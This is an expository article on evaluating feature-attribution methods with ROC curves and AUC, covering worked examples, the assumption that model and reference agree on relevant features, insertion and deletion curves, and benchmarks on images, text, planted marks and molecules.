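# Evaluating feature-attribution methods with ROC curves and AUC

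## How attribution scores become a ROC curve, and what must be assumed

A feature-attribution method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it mattered. Dozens of these methods exist, and researchers often compare them using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool for evaluating classifiers and diagnostic tests. A researcher obtains a list of the parts that should matter, checks how well the scores distinguish them from the other parts, and summarizes the result as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An area of 1 means that every part on the list scored higher than every part off it, while random scores give an area of about 0.5.

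Computing the ROC curve takes a few lines of code. It is harder to say what the curve shows about an attribution method, because the curve is scored against a list of features that should matter, while the method is supposed to identify the features that did matter to a particular model.

### Models, features and attribution scores

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. Each entry in the list is a feature. The list might encode the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the atoms of a molecule. For a photograph, the returned number might be the strength of the evidence that it shows a bird. A training program adjusts the model's internal settings, often millions of them, until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Training does not show the people who run the program which features the finished model relies on.

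Attribution methods try to fill that gap. As Sarpong and Commey set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method takes a model and an input with d features and returns d numbers, one per feature. Each of these numbers is an attribution score. Three methods come up again and again:

- The gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one nudges a feature slightly.
- Integrated Gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a neutral input (the baseline, for instance a black image) to the real one.
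- SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change in output when a feature joins the others, over every order in which the features could join.

These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives it all to the second feature if the baseline is (1, 0). Krishna and colleagues, whose work the survey cites, found large differences on real tasks. They compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A user who wants one explanation has to choose a method, and would like some evidence to guide the choice.

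### From scores to a curve

The evaluation starts with a reference that labels every feature as relevant or irrelevant. Many papers call this reference the ground truth. The labels may come from people who outlined a bird in a photograph, from a rule of chemistry, or from researchers who planted a pattern in artificial data.

Next, the researcher lowers a threshold from above the highest attribution score, selecting each feature once its score reaches the threshold. At each step, the researcher records two shares. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of relevant features selected, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of irrelevant features selected. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR, from the bottom left corner, where no features are selected, to the top right, where all are. The rates can change only when the threshold reaches a feature's score, so it is enough to compute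 them at each distinct score. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, sweep the threshold in this way for a closely related curve. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, apply the ROC version to images, using attributions as the classifier scores and human annotations as the reference.

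An example with eight features shows all of this on a small scale. An attribution method gives them the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, in that order. The reference marks features 1, 3 and 4 as relevant, which leaves five irrelevant ones. At a threshold of 0.5, features 1, 2 and 3 are in. Two of the three relevant features are among them, so TPR is 2/3, and one of the five irrelevant features is, so FPR is 1/5. The whole sweep looks like this:

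| Threshold | Feature that comes in | Reference label | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | relevant | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | irrelevant | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | relevant | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | relevant | 1 | 1/5 |
| 0.3 | 5 | irrelevant | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | irrelevant | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | irrelevant | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0 | 8 | irrelevant | 1 | 1 |

The curve moves right by 1/5 each time an irrelevant feature is added, and its height then is the share of relevant features already added. Feature 2 is added at a height of 1/3, and the other four irrelevant features are added at a height of 1. The area is therefore 1/5 × (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 13/15, or about 0.867.

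This way of adding up the area also explains a second reading of it. For each irrelevant feature, the sum counts the relevant features that outscored it. The area is thus the share of all pairs, one relevant feature and one irrelevant, in which the relevant feature has the higher score. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, give the general formula. With m relevant features, whose scores are r₁ to rₘ, and n irrelevant features, whose scores are u₁ to uₙ,

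AUC = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(rᵢ, uⱼ),

where s is 1 if rᵢ is greater than uⱼ, 1/2 if the two are equal, and 0 if rᵢ is smaller. In the example there are 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, and the method gets two of them wrong, since feature 2 outscores features 3 and 4. That leaves 13/15 again. If features 2 and 3 had both scored 0.65, their pair would count half and the AUC would be 13.5/15, or 0.9. A method that gives every feature the same score ties every pair and gets exactly 0.5.

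The attribution AUC measures how well attribution scores sort features. Machine learning papers also report a model AUC, which measures how well the model's predictions separate classes, such as photographs of birds from other photographs. A model with an excellent model AUC can have attributions no better than chance, and the reverse is also possible.

The pairwise formula depends only on which of two scores is larger. Squaring all eight scores in the example changes all but the last, but the AUC stays at 13/15. As Gneiting and Walz note, any strictly increasing transformation leaves the AUC unchanged. AUC can therefore compare gradients with SHAP values even though they are on different scales. However, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) point out in *WOMBAT*, a benchmark of explanation methods for molecules, that an AUC of 1 guarantees only that some threshold separates the relevant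 features from the rest. The margin may be tiny, and a user who has no reference, as is normal outside a benchmark, cannot find the threshold.

A method that does well at one cutoff can still rank features less accurately overall than other methods. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to score the words of a text and compared it with thirteen other methods on three datasets. The network had the best F1 (a measure of overlap at one fixed cutoff) on all three, but some gradient-based methods had a higher AUC on two. AUC also doesn't reflect how rare the relevant features are, whereas average precision does.

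### The agreement assumption

Nothing in the calculation so far has involved the model. The inputs were eight scores and eight labels.

Suppose that inspecting the model shows that its prediction depends only on features 1, 2 and 3. The attribution method ranked exactly these three highest, so its ranking is as faithful to the model as a ranking can be, yet its AUC is still 0.867. A second method ranks features 1, 3 and 4 highest, followed by feature 2. Its AUC is 1.0, although it ranks feature 4, which the model ignores, above feature 2, which the model uses. If the reference had marked the features the model uses, the faithful method would have an AUC of 1.0 and the second method 14/15, or 0.933.

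To treat attribution AUC as a measure of the method's quality, we must assume that the model's prediction depends on the features the reference marks as relevant, and on no others. We call this the agreement assumption because the model and the reference must agree on which features matter. Its two parts can fail separately, with different effects.

One half of the assumption is that the model uses every marked feature. Suppose that it uses features 1 and 3 but ignores feature 4. A faithful method then gives zero to feature 4 and to all five unmarked features. Features 1 and 3 each score higher than the five unmarked features, which makes ten correctly ordered pairs. Feature 4 ties in its five pairs, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 12.5/15, or 0.833, instead of 1, even though the method is faithful.

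We must also assume that the model uses no unmarked feature. Suppose it uses feature 2 as well as features 1, 3 and 4. The AUC of a faithful method then depends on how heavily the model relies on feature 2. If feature 2 is the most important of the four, the method ranks it above the three marked features, loses those three pairs and gets an AUC of 0.8. If it is the least important, the method loses no pairs and gets 1.0, so nobody could tell from the score that the reference left out a feature.

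Researchers usually argue from the data that the assumption holds. Baer (2026), writing about *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building artificial time series, gives the common reasoning that if the planted pattern is the only thing that distinguishes the classes, and the model is accurate, then the model probably relies on the pattern. Baer adds that this can fail because the process that generates the data may leave other traces, such as a systematic difference in signal statistics between the classes, and the model may learn those instead. Machine-learning researchers call such traces shortcuts.

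*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports this problem in an earlier dataset, whose reference was based on the division between foreground and background. A model trained on that dataset could reach high accuracy on the foreground alone, on the background alone, and on both together, so high accuracy did not show which of the two the model was using. The paper's remedy is to modify the data so that a model must use the target features to be accurate.

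*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, also uses artificial data. It argues that the outline of a bird in an ordinary photograph is not a safe reference, because the model may also use background cues. Its test images therefore show circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class. This design gives good reason to think the model uses no unmarked feature, but weaker reason to think it uses every marked one. A network might tell a filled triangle from a filled square by the corners and make little use of most of the pixels in between.

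Even a perfectly accurate model may not use the whole pattern, since it needs only enough of it to get the answer right. Baer and colleagues seem to have encountered this. In some of their artificial series, the relevant pattern was a stretch of raised values, and the reference marked the whole stretch, but the attributions seemed to cluster where the level changed. The researchers concede that a model may legitimately rely on such points, and that standard metrics may then underestimate the quality of the attributions.

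When the assumption is in doubt, a low AUC may mean either that the attribution method misdescribed the model or that the model learned something other than what the reference marks. Which of the two happened cannot be determined from the attribution alone. Matuszek and colleagues take this ambiguity as the starting point of their benchmark.

A high AUC is also ambiguous, because a method that uses no information about the model can score above chance and even beat an attribution method that does. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested an edge detector that scores each pixel by how much its brightness differs from that of its eight neighbours. On images from the Open Images collection, with human annotations as the reference, the edge detector got an AUC of 0.606. Integrated Gradients, which does use the model, got 0.557 with a black baseline and 0.572 with the average of a black and a white one.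 The edge detector can do well here because people annotate objects, and objects have edges.

An explanation is usually called faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people think should matter. Sarpong and Commey object that comparisons with human annotations conflate faithfulness and plausibility. The agreement assumption would justify inferring one from the other.

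### Choices that change the number

Even with the reference fixed, two researchers can compute different AUCs from the same attributions. Three decisions account for much of the difference.

The first concerns the sign of the scores. Many methods return negative scores for features that pushed the output down. If feature 4 in the example had scored −0.4 instead of 0.4, ranking by signed score would put it last. It would lose all five of its pairs, and the AUC would drop to 9/15, or 0.6. Ranking by absolute value would keep the AUC at 0.867. The right choice depends on what the labels mean. Absolute values are appropriate if "relevant" means that the feature made a difference in either direction, but not if it means that the feature supported the predicted class, because they give full credit for evidence against that class. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses three separate references, one for positive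 contributions, one for negative contributions and one for both together, and notes that some methods cannot return negative scores at all.

Researchers implicitly make the same decision when they combine scores. An atom in a molecule enters the model as several numbers, which encode its element and how many hydrogen atoms it carries, and each number gets its own score. Matuszek and colleagues sum the absolute values of these scores to get one score per atom. An atom whose numbers score 0.5 and −0.5 therefore gets 1. If they had summed the scores before taking the absolute value, the same atom would have got 0.

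A benchmark also contains many inputs, and the researcher can compute an AUC for each input and average the results, or pool the features of all inputs into one large ranking. Matuszek and colleagues average over molecules. Mihaila reports one figure per dataset, over the words of all its texts. The gap between the two procedures can be wide in either direction, as two invented cases show:

| Scores of relevant features | Scores of irrelevant features | Mean of per-input AUCs | Pooled AUC |
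|---|---|---|---|
| Input A: 0.9; input B: 0.3 | Input A: 0.5, 0.4; input B: 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Input C: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8; input D: 0.1 | Input C: 0.8; input D: 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

For inputs A and B, the method ranks the features perfectly within each input. Pooling lowers the AUC because the relevant feature of input B scores lower than the irrelevant features of input A, a comparison that no user of the explanations would make. For inputs C and D, the method gives all features of an input the same score, so the user can't tell which are relevant. Pooling still raises the AUC, because the input with higher scores has more relevant features. The average of the per-input AUCs is therefore a better measure of how good the explanations of single predictions are. It is also unaffected if a method's scores are larger on some inputs than on others.

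Averaging the AUC over inputs runs into a problem when every feature of an input has the same label, because there are no pairs to compare and the formula divides by zero. Gneiting and Walz rule this case out by assuming at least one item of each kind. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, sets the AUC to 1/2 for convenience. Matuszek and colleagues leave out molecules that consist entirely of the relevant pattern, and they test molecules without the pattern differently, by checking whether any atom stands out when none should. The choice can change the result. If a method averages 0.9 on eighty inputs and another twenty have only one label, leaving the twenty out gives 0.9 and setting them to 1/2 gives 0.82. Pooling avoids the problem only because it compares the features of those twenty inputs with the features of others.

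### Insertion and deletion curves

Papers on attribution also use "AUC" for the area under an insertion or deletion curve, which is not a ROC curve. An insertion curve begins with an input from which the researcher has removed all information, such as a heavily blurred image. The researcher restores the features one at a time, highest attribution score first, and records the model's output after each step. A deletion curve begins with the intact input, and the researcher removes features in the same order. If the attributions are faithful, the output should rise quickly under insertion and fall quickly under deletion, so a good result is a large insertion area or a small deletion area.

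Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the area under the insertion curve as

AUC_ins = (1 / d) × Σᵢ c(i),

where d is the number of features and c(i) measures how close the model's output is to its output on the full input once the i highest-ranked features are back. The vertical axis shows the behaviour of the model, and the horizontal axis counts features. No labels enter anywhere, so the method needs no reference and no agreement assumption.

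In the eight-feature example, suppose the model uses features 1, 2 and 3, and each contributes a third of the output. The faithful method restores the full output after three steps, so its insertion area is (1/3 + 2/3 + 6) / 8, or 0.875. The rival method, which follows the reference, adds feature 4 at the third step and scores 0.833, so the insertion area ranks the two methods correctly. No method could score above 0.875 here, because even a perfect ranking takes three steps to restore the full output. The maximum insertion area therefore varies with the model and the input, unlike the maximum attribution AUC.

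The Open Images results are similar. Besides attribution AUC, Kapishnikov and colleagues computed the area under a curve that reveals only the highlighted regions of an image and records the model's confidence. On this measure, Integrated Gradients with the black and white baseline scores 0.694 and the edge detector scores 0.537, which reverses their ranking under the human annotations.

Comparisons across more methods find little agreement between the two styles of evaluation. *AttributionLab* ranked eight methods by their overlap (F1) with a designed reference, then by insertion and by deletion. The reference-based ranking had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the insertion ranking and 0.47 with the deletion ranking. Baer and colleagues compared a reference-based score with one based on removing features, and found average correlations between −0.18 and 0.291, depending on the dataset and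 class.

When the reference and a feature-removal test disagree, the test may be at fault. Removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the results. Møller and colleagues follow the standard practice of using a blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a fall in the output may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the importance of what is missing. Removing features one at a time can mislead even when the model handles every altered input sensibly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes a model that responds if either of two features is present, and an input that contains both. Removing either one first leaves the output unchanged, so the evaluation treats that feature as useless.

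## Images and texts with the relevant parts marked by people

The most direct way to get a reference is to ask people to outline the object in a photograph or underline the words that make a film review positive.

The use of AUC with human references comes from research on eye movements. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) calls AUC the most widely used measure of how well a program predicts where people look in an image. The pixels that observers looked at count as relevant. This use of AUC needs no agreement assumption, because the goal is to predict where people look and the reference records where they looked. Kapishnikov and colleagues cite that paper for the measure they used in 2021, but they compared a human reference with attribution scores, which describe a neural network.

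### An edge detector among the attribution methods

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG), their variant of Integrated Gradients (IG). IG changes all pixels together along a straight path and picks up noise from steep gradients at pixels that have little to do with the prediction. At each step, Guided IG changes only the tenth of the pixels with the smallest gradients, so that its path avoids the steepest regions. One version also forces the path back to IG's straight line at 20 points, called anchors.

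The team ran photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, through three networks, using 3,838 to 4,016 images for each. They added 5,000 photographs from Open Images and 165 photographs of retinas, which they tested on a network trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They kept an everyday photograph only if people had annotated it and the network had ranked its class among its top five predictions.

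Besides IG and plain gradients, the comparison included Blur IG, which sharpens a blurred image instead of brightening a black one, and GradCAM, which scores regions by the activity of the network's filters. SmoothGrad averages the attributions of several noisy copies of an image, and XRAI combines the scores within each segment of the image. Both work on top of another method. These are the mean AUCs with a black baseline:

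| Method | ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, MobileNet | Retinas | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.643 | 0.606 |
| Gradients | 0.650 | 0.634 | 0.614 | 0.801 | 0.505 |
| IG | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.629 | 0.833 | 0.557 |
| Blur IG | 0.663 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.830 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.619 | 0.630 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.863 | 0.624 |
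| GradCAM | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.776 | 0.837 | 0.474 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.637 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.731 | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| XRAI with Guided IG | 0.821 | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.630 | 0.718 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.809 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 0.831 | 0.719 |

Guided IG, alone or with XRAI, has the best score in every column. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so its three ImageNet scores, all about 0.61, differ by 0.001 only because each network had a slightly different selection of images. About 0.61 is therefore a more sensible baseline for these photographs than 0.5, and plain gradients on MobileNet score 0.003 above it.

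Scoring above the floor set by edges does not prove that a method has learned something about the network either, because photographs contain other clues to where the object is. In eye-movement research, *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some programs raise their AUC considerably just by giving more weight to the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put their subject in the centre, so centre weighting would probably also raise AUC when the reference is an outline of the object. Part of XRAI's advantage may come from a similar effect. Annotators mark whole objects, and scores spread over whole segments fit a whole object better than scattered pixels do, whether or not the network uses all of it.

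SmoothGrad raises the AUC of IG from 0.655 to 0.773 on ImageNet with Inception, but lowers it from 0.833 to 0.637 on the retina images, where the marked regions have a different shape. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser attributions suit the retina images better. That seems likely, since the signs of retinopathy are often tiny spots. If so, a method gets a higher AUC for matching the texture of the annotations, which doesn't mean it describes the network better.

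*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had already warned against judging attributions by eye for this reason, having found that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to those of some attribution methods. Using an AUC instead makes the judgement repeatable, but it still compares the attributions with human knowledge, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) stresses is independent of the model.

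The AUC does not always go wrong. On ImageNet with Inception, the team's confidence test, in which the network sees only the highlighted regions, ranks the methods in almost the same order as the AUC does, from the edge detector (0.371) through gradients (0.431) and IG (0.499) to GradCAM (0.739). Perhaps networks that learned to name the main object in ImageNet photographs mostly use that object. On Open Images the two tests disagree. GradCAM's AUC of 0.474 is worse than that of random scores, so a researcher using only the AUC would have rejected it, yet it gets 0.662 on the confidence test, well above the edge detector.

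*XRAI* (2019), which introduced both the XRAI method and the confidence test, had reported a similar match on ImageNet. It concluded that the confidence test could replace human outlines where none exist. If the aim is to learn about the network, human outlines are the substitute, because only the confidence test uses the network's output.

### Words in a prompt

With text, annotators mark words instead of pixels. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) score the words of a prompt without access to the language model's internals. gSMILE makes variants of the prompt by removing or replacing words, sends each variant to the model, and measures how much the answer differs in meaning from the original answer. It then fits a linear regression to estimate how much each word contributes to that difference, giving more weight to variants closer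 to the original prompt. The regression coefficients are the attribution scores.

In the example prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the reference marks "meaning" and "life". The full test used ten prompts, with the key words labeled 1 and the rest labeled 0. The mean attribution AUC was 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.88 for Claude 2.1.

These references are small. The example prompt has two relevant words and four irrelevant ones, which gives eight pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant word. Over ten prompts of that length, the 0.04 difference between Claude 2.1 and the other models is about three pairs out of eighty. A rule that scores every noun 1 and every other word 0 is the text counterpart of the edge detector, and it gets a perfect AUC on the example without using any language model. Unless we know how such a rule does on all ten prompts, we cannot tell how much of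 the 0.84 is due to GPT-3.5.

Dehghani and colleagues separately report a result they call faithfulness, which is the correlation across the three language models between the attribution AUC and the accuracy others had published for each model on standard benchmarks. The correlation is 0.994, but two of the models have the same AUC and almost the same accuracy (0.70 and 0.69), so there are in effect only two points, and any two points fit a straight line. Adding more models would not show which words a model relied on, because neither the AUC nor the accuracy measures that.

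People also don't always agree on which words should matter. For *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators marked the relevant passages in the same three samples from each of several datasets. Their agreement was high on one dataset, moderate on two and generally low on the others. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech, keeps this disagreement in the reference by grading each word by how much the annotators agreed on it. This records people's views more accurately, but it doesn't make the reference a better guide to which words the model uses.

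### Grading the model instead of the method

Kapishnikov and colleagues used the AUC to compare attribution methods on a fixed network, while Dehghani and colleagues used it to compare language models with a fixed attribution method, crediting Claude 2.1 with the more precise attribution pattern. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, accept only the second use. They argue that when people supply the reference, the evaluation primarily measures the quality of the model.

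In a benchmark study, Saporta and colleagues compared attribution maps for chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines, found a poor match, and concluded that clinicians could not rely on the maps. Baniecki and colleagues suspected that the networks were at fault rather than the maps. They trained a network to recognize 14 conditions, then made two altered versions of it with extra training that moved its GradCAM maps into the radiologists' outlines in one version and out of them in the other.

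For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the model AUC was nearly the same for the original (0.84), the version with maps inside the outlines (0.84) and the version with maps outside them (0.83). The hit rate, the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline, was 0.11, 0.58 and 0.03 respectively. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, in which the area around the heart is enlarged, both altered versions had a model AUC of 0.87, but the hit rate was 0.93 with maps inside the outlines and 0.00 with maps outside.

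The experiment used GradCAM throughout, so a ranking of attribution methods based on one of these networks might look quite different on another. But this does not show that the altered networks began using different parts of the X-ray. The extra training acted on the maps, and Baniecki and colleagues note that one can change an explanation without any loss in the model's performance. Perhaps the networks kept using the same parts of the image and only learned to produce different maps, in which case GradCAM would be at fault.

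It is safer to conclude, as Baniecki and colleagues do, that the score describes the model and method together. The size of the effect also depends on this pairing. In a larger experiment with three network designs and four other attribution methods, they measured the share of top-scoring pixels that fell inside the outline. The gap in this share between the inward and outward versions was about 0.1 or less in all but two of 23 combinations.

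Even when all methods are compared on the same network, the result still depends on that network, for the reason shown in the eight-feature example. If the network uses something outside the outline, a method that reports this scores lower than a method that misses it.

### Plausibility as a goal of its own

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives two reasons not to use human labels to test faithfulness. First, people need explanations because they don't understand how the model works, so they can't supply the correct ones. Second, users need explanations of wrong predictions as well as correct ones, but annotations reflect what a model should do. The Guided IG test illustrates the second problem because it excluded all everyday photographs whose correct class the network did not rank in its top five. The network is least likely to have used the marked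 object in those photographs, and an engineer would most want to know what it used in them.

A defender of human references can accept these objections and still argue that explanations are for people. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as necessary for understanding an explanation, and understanding as necessary for finding it useful. A radiologist who can't understand a heat map won't use it, however faithful it is. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging, therefore checks heat maps against the areas radiologists mark and assesses the maps' consistency separately.

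*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) gives no support to the idea that explanations are more useful when they match human annotations better. People classified images with the help of a network and its heat maps, and the study measured the correlation between their accuracy and how well the heat maps matched the annotations. The correlation was 0.22 in the most favourable setting and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the others. These results do not settle the question, because the study covered only two attribution methods, used measures of overlap and pointing instead of AUC, and computed the correlations only on images that the network had classified correctly.

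Plausible explanations can also do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same worry about language models, whose persuasive explanations can hide their reliance on spurious correlations.

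An AUC against human marks still has some value if it is reported as a measure of plausibility. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a hate-speech benchmark in which annotators highlight the words that justify their decision, and it lists AUC against those words as a plausibility measure. An engineer who wants to find out what a model is doing needs a different criterion for choosing an attribution method.

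### Making the model use a planted mark

Another way to get a reference is to alter the data so that we know which features the model must use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues do this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* with photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse. The procedure has three steps.

1. Weaken the labels. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that looks only at the original photograph can then expect an accuracy of at most p* = max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.7, even a perfect ornithologist will be right only 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, the species says nothing about the label.
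2. Plant a mark that follows the new labels. For instance, put a watermark on every photograph whose new label is positive and leave the others alone. A model that looks for the watermark can now be right every time.
3. Train a model on the altered photographs and test it on new ones that have gone through the same two steps. If its expected accuracy is above p*, it must be using the mark, because nothing else in the photographs could have taken it that far.

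A model that ignores the mark can still score above p* by luck on a finite test, and the binomial distribution gives the probability. With 200 test photographs and p* = 0.5, such a model has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁴³ of reaching 95% accuracy. With p* = 0.7, it has about a 7% chance of reaching 75%, so a narrow margin over p* is weak evidence that a model uses the mark.

The reference must also cover every place where a mark could appear. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a model can recognize a negative photograph by its bare top edge. An attribution method that highlights the top edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks of this kind marked only the region that belonged to the class in question, so they could count correct attributions as wrong.

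They added up the absolute attribution scores and measured what share fell inside the region, rather than computing an AUC. The choice matters because the region contains many pixels that the model may not need. If the model uses only a quarter of the region, a faithful method that gives every unused pixel a score of zero places 100% of its attribution inside the region. Its AUC would be only 0.625, since three quarters of the pixels in the region would tie with the pixels outside it.

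Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image networks with r = 0.5 and one of five marks: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. They examined the 70% of networks that got more than 95% of the test photographs right. A good method should have put nearly all of its attribution inside the marked region, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image, where random scores would have put 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reasons for a negative prediction. Making the marks more visible did not reliably help, except for SHAP on watermarks.

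The text experiments used beer reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The first model they tested used attention, which weights each position in a text before the model combines them. Many researchers have interpreted those weights as attribution scores. The model's accuracy was above 97%, so it was clearly using the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

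In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review followed the label. When this was the first half, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention over eleven training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. An explanation that varies this much between training runs is hard to use. One reason may be that this model mixes information from neighbouring words into each position before it applies attention, so the weight on a noun may partly reflect the article in front of it.

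Rationale models did much better. Such a model first selects some words and then classifies the text from the selection alone. When all articles followed the label, the selections were close to the best possible, except those of one model, which tended to pick the first few words of every review. In the harder version, the models still selected almost nothing but articles, but they missed some of the useful ones and picked some useless ones, especially when the selector was trained with reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that the classifier receives only the selected words, but the classifier may ignore many of them.

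The model's accuracy does not show that it uses only the mark. When r is above 0.5, the bird is informative too. Zhou and colleagues calculate from Shapley values that the mark gets a share of at least 1.5 − r of the credit for a perfect model's accuracy, which is 60% when r is 0.9. That share rises to 100% when r is 0.5, but attribution methods usually explain the model's numerical output for the predicted class, not its accuracy. That output could vary with the bird's plumage without changing the predicted class. Some of the attribution outside the regions may therefore have been correct.

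High accuracy also does not show that the model uses the mark on every input. With r = 0.7, a model could reach 80% accuracy by reading the watermark on a third of the photographs and judging the rest by the bird, since 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 70% = 80%. A faithful method would then highlight the bird in two-thirds of the photographs, and the benchmark would count this as an error. The problem is smaller at higher accuracy, since such a model would have to read the watermark on at least 93% of the photographs to reach 98%.

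Finally, the guarantee applies only to models trained on the altered data. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run of their attribution methods on models that are certain to use a known feature before applying them to the model they care about. Passing the dry run with one kind of mark is limited reassurance, because in these experiments even SHAP's performance depended strongly on which mark the model had learned.

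## Molecules labelled by a known chemical rule

In chemistry, researchers can know what a model must use by inventing the labels without changing the inputs, whereas Zhou and colleagues had to alter their photographs. The researchers choose a rule such as "contains a carbonyl and no phenyl", use it to label real molecules, and train a network on them. A program can find the atoms of each fragment in the rule, and those atoms serve as the reference.

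*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "attribution AUC" for the resulting score. The team was interested in drug discovery, where networks predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein. A chemist who wants to improve a drug also needs to know which parts of the molecule do the binding. The team invented 16 imaginary proteins because nobody knows the full answer for a real one.

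### Sixteen invented binding rules

Each rule combines up to four fragments from a list of ten, using randomly chosen "and", "or" and "not". The list includes phenyl (a ring of six carbon atoms), ether (an oxygen atom between two carbon atoms), carbonyl (a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen) and primary amine (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogen atoms).

The molecules came from Zinc12, a public database. Chemists don't choose molecules at random, so some fragments occur together more often than others. To counter this, the team took 1,200 molecules for each combination of present and absent fragments. A rule with three fragments has eight combinations, or 9,600 molecules. The team kept about a tenth of these for testing.

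This balance makes it hard for a network to ignore a fragment. Under the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", a network that did not use ethers could not tell the binders from the molecules that have only the amine and the phenyl, so its model AUC would be at most 0.93. But the balance covers only the fragments in the rule. Other structures may still be more common in molecules with an ether than in those without, and a network can learn to use them.

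The team trained a graph convolution network and a message-passing network on each rule. Both take numbers that describe the atoms and pairs of atoms in a molecule. The team then computed attribution scores with Integrated Gradients, using a blank molecule (all numbers zero) as the baseline. They added blank molecules to the training data and labelled half of them as binders, so that the network's output for the baseline was a neutral 0.5. They split the score of each pair equally between its two atoms to get one score per atom.

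For one molecule under the rule "phenyl", the six ring atoms scored 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the highest score outside the ring was 0.03. The attribution AUC is therefore 1.0, but a chemist looking at a heat map of these scores might notice only three of the six ring atoms.

### Forbidden fragments and several correct answers

If a rule forbids a fragment, the atoms of that fragment should push the output down and get negative scores. McCloskey and colleagues therefore compute two AUCs. For required fragments they use the scores as they are, and for forbidden ones they first multiply all scores by −1 so that the most negative score ranks highest. A molecule's attribution AUC is the average of the two.

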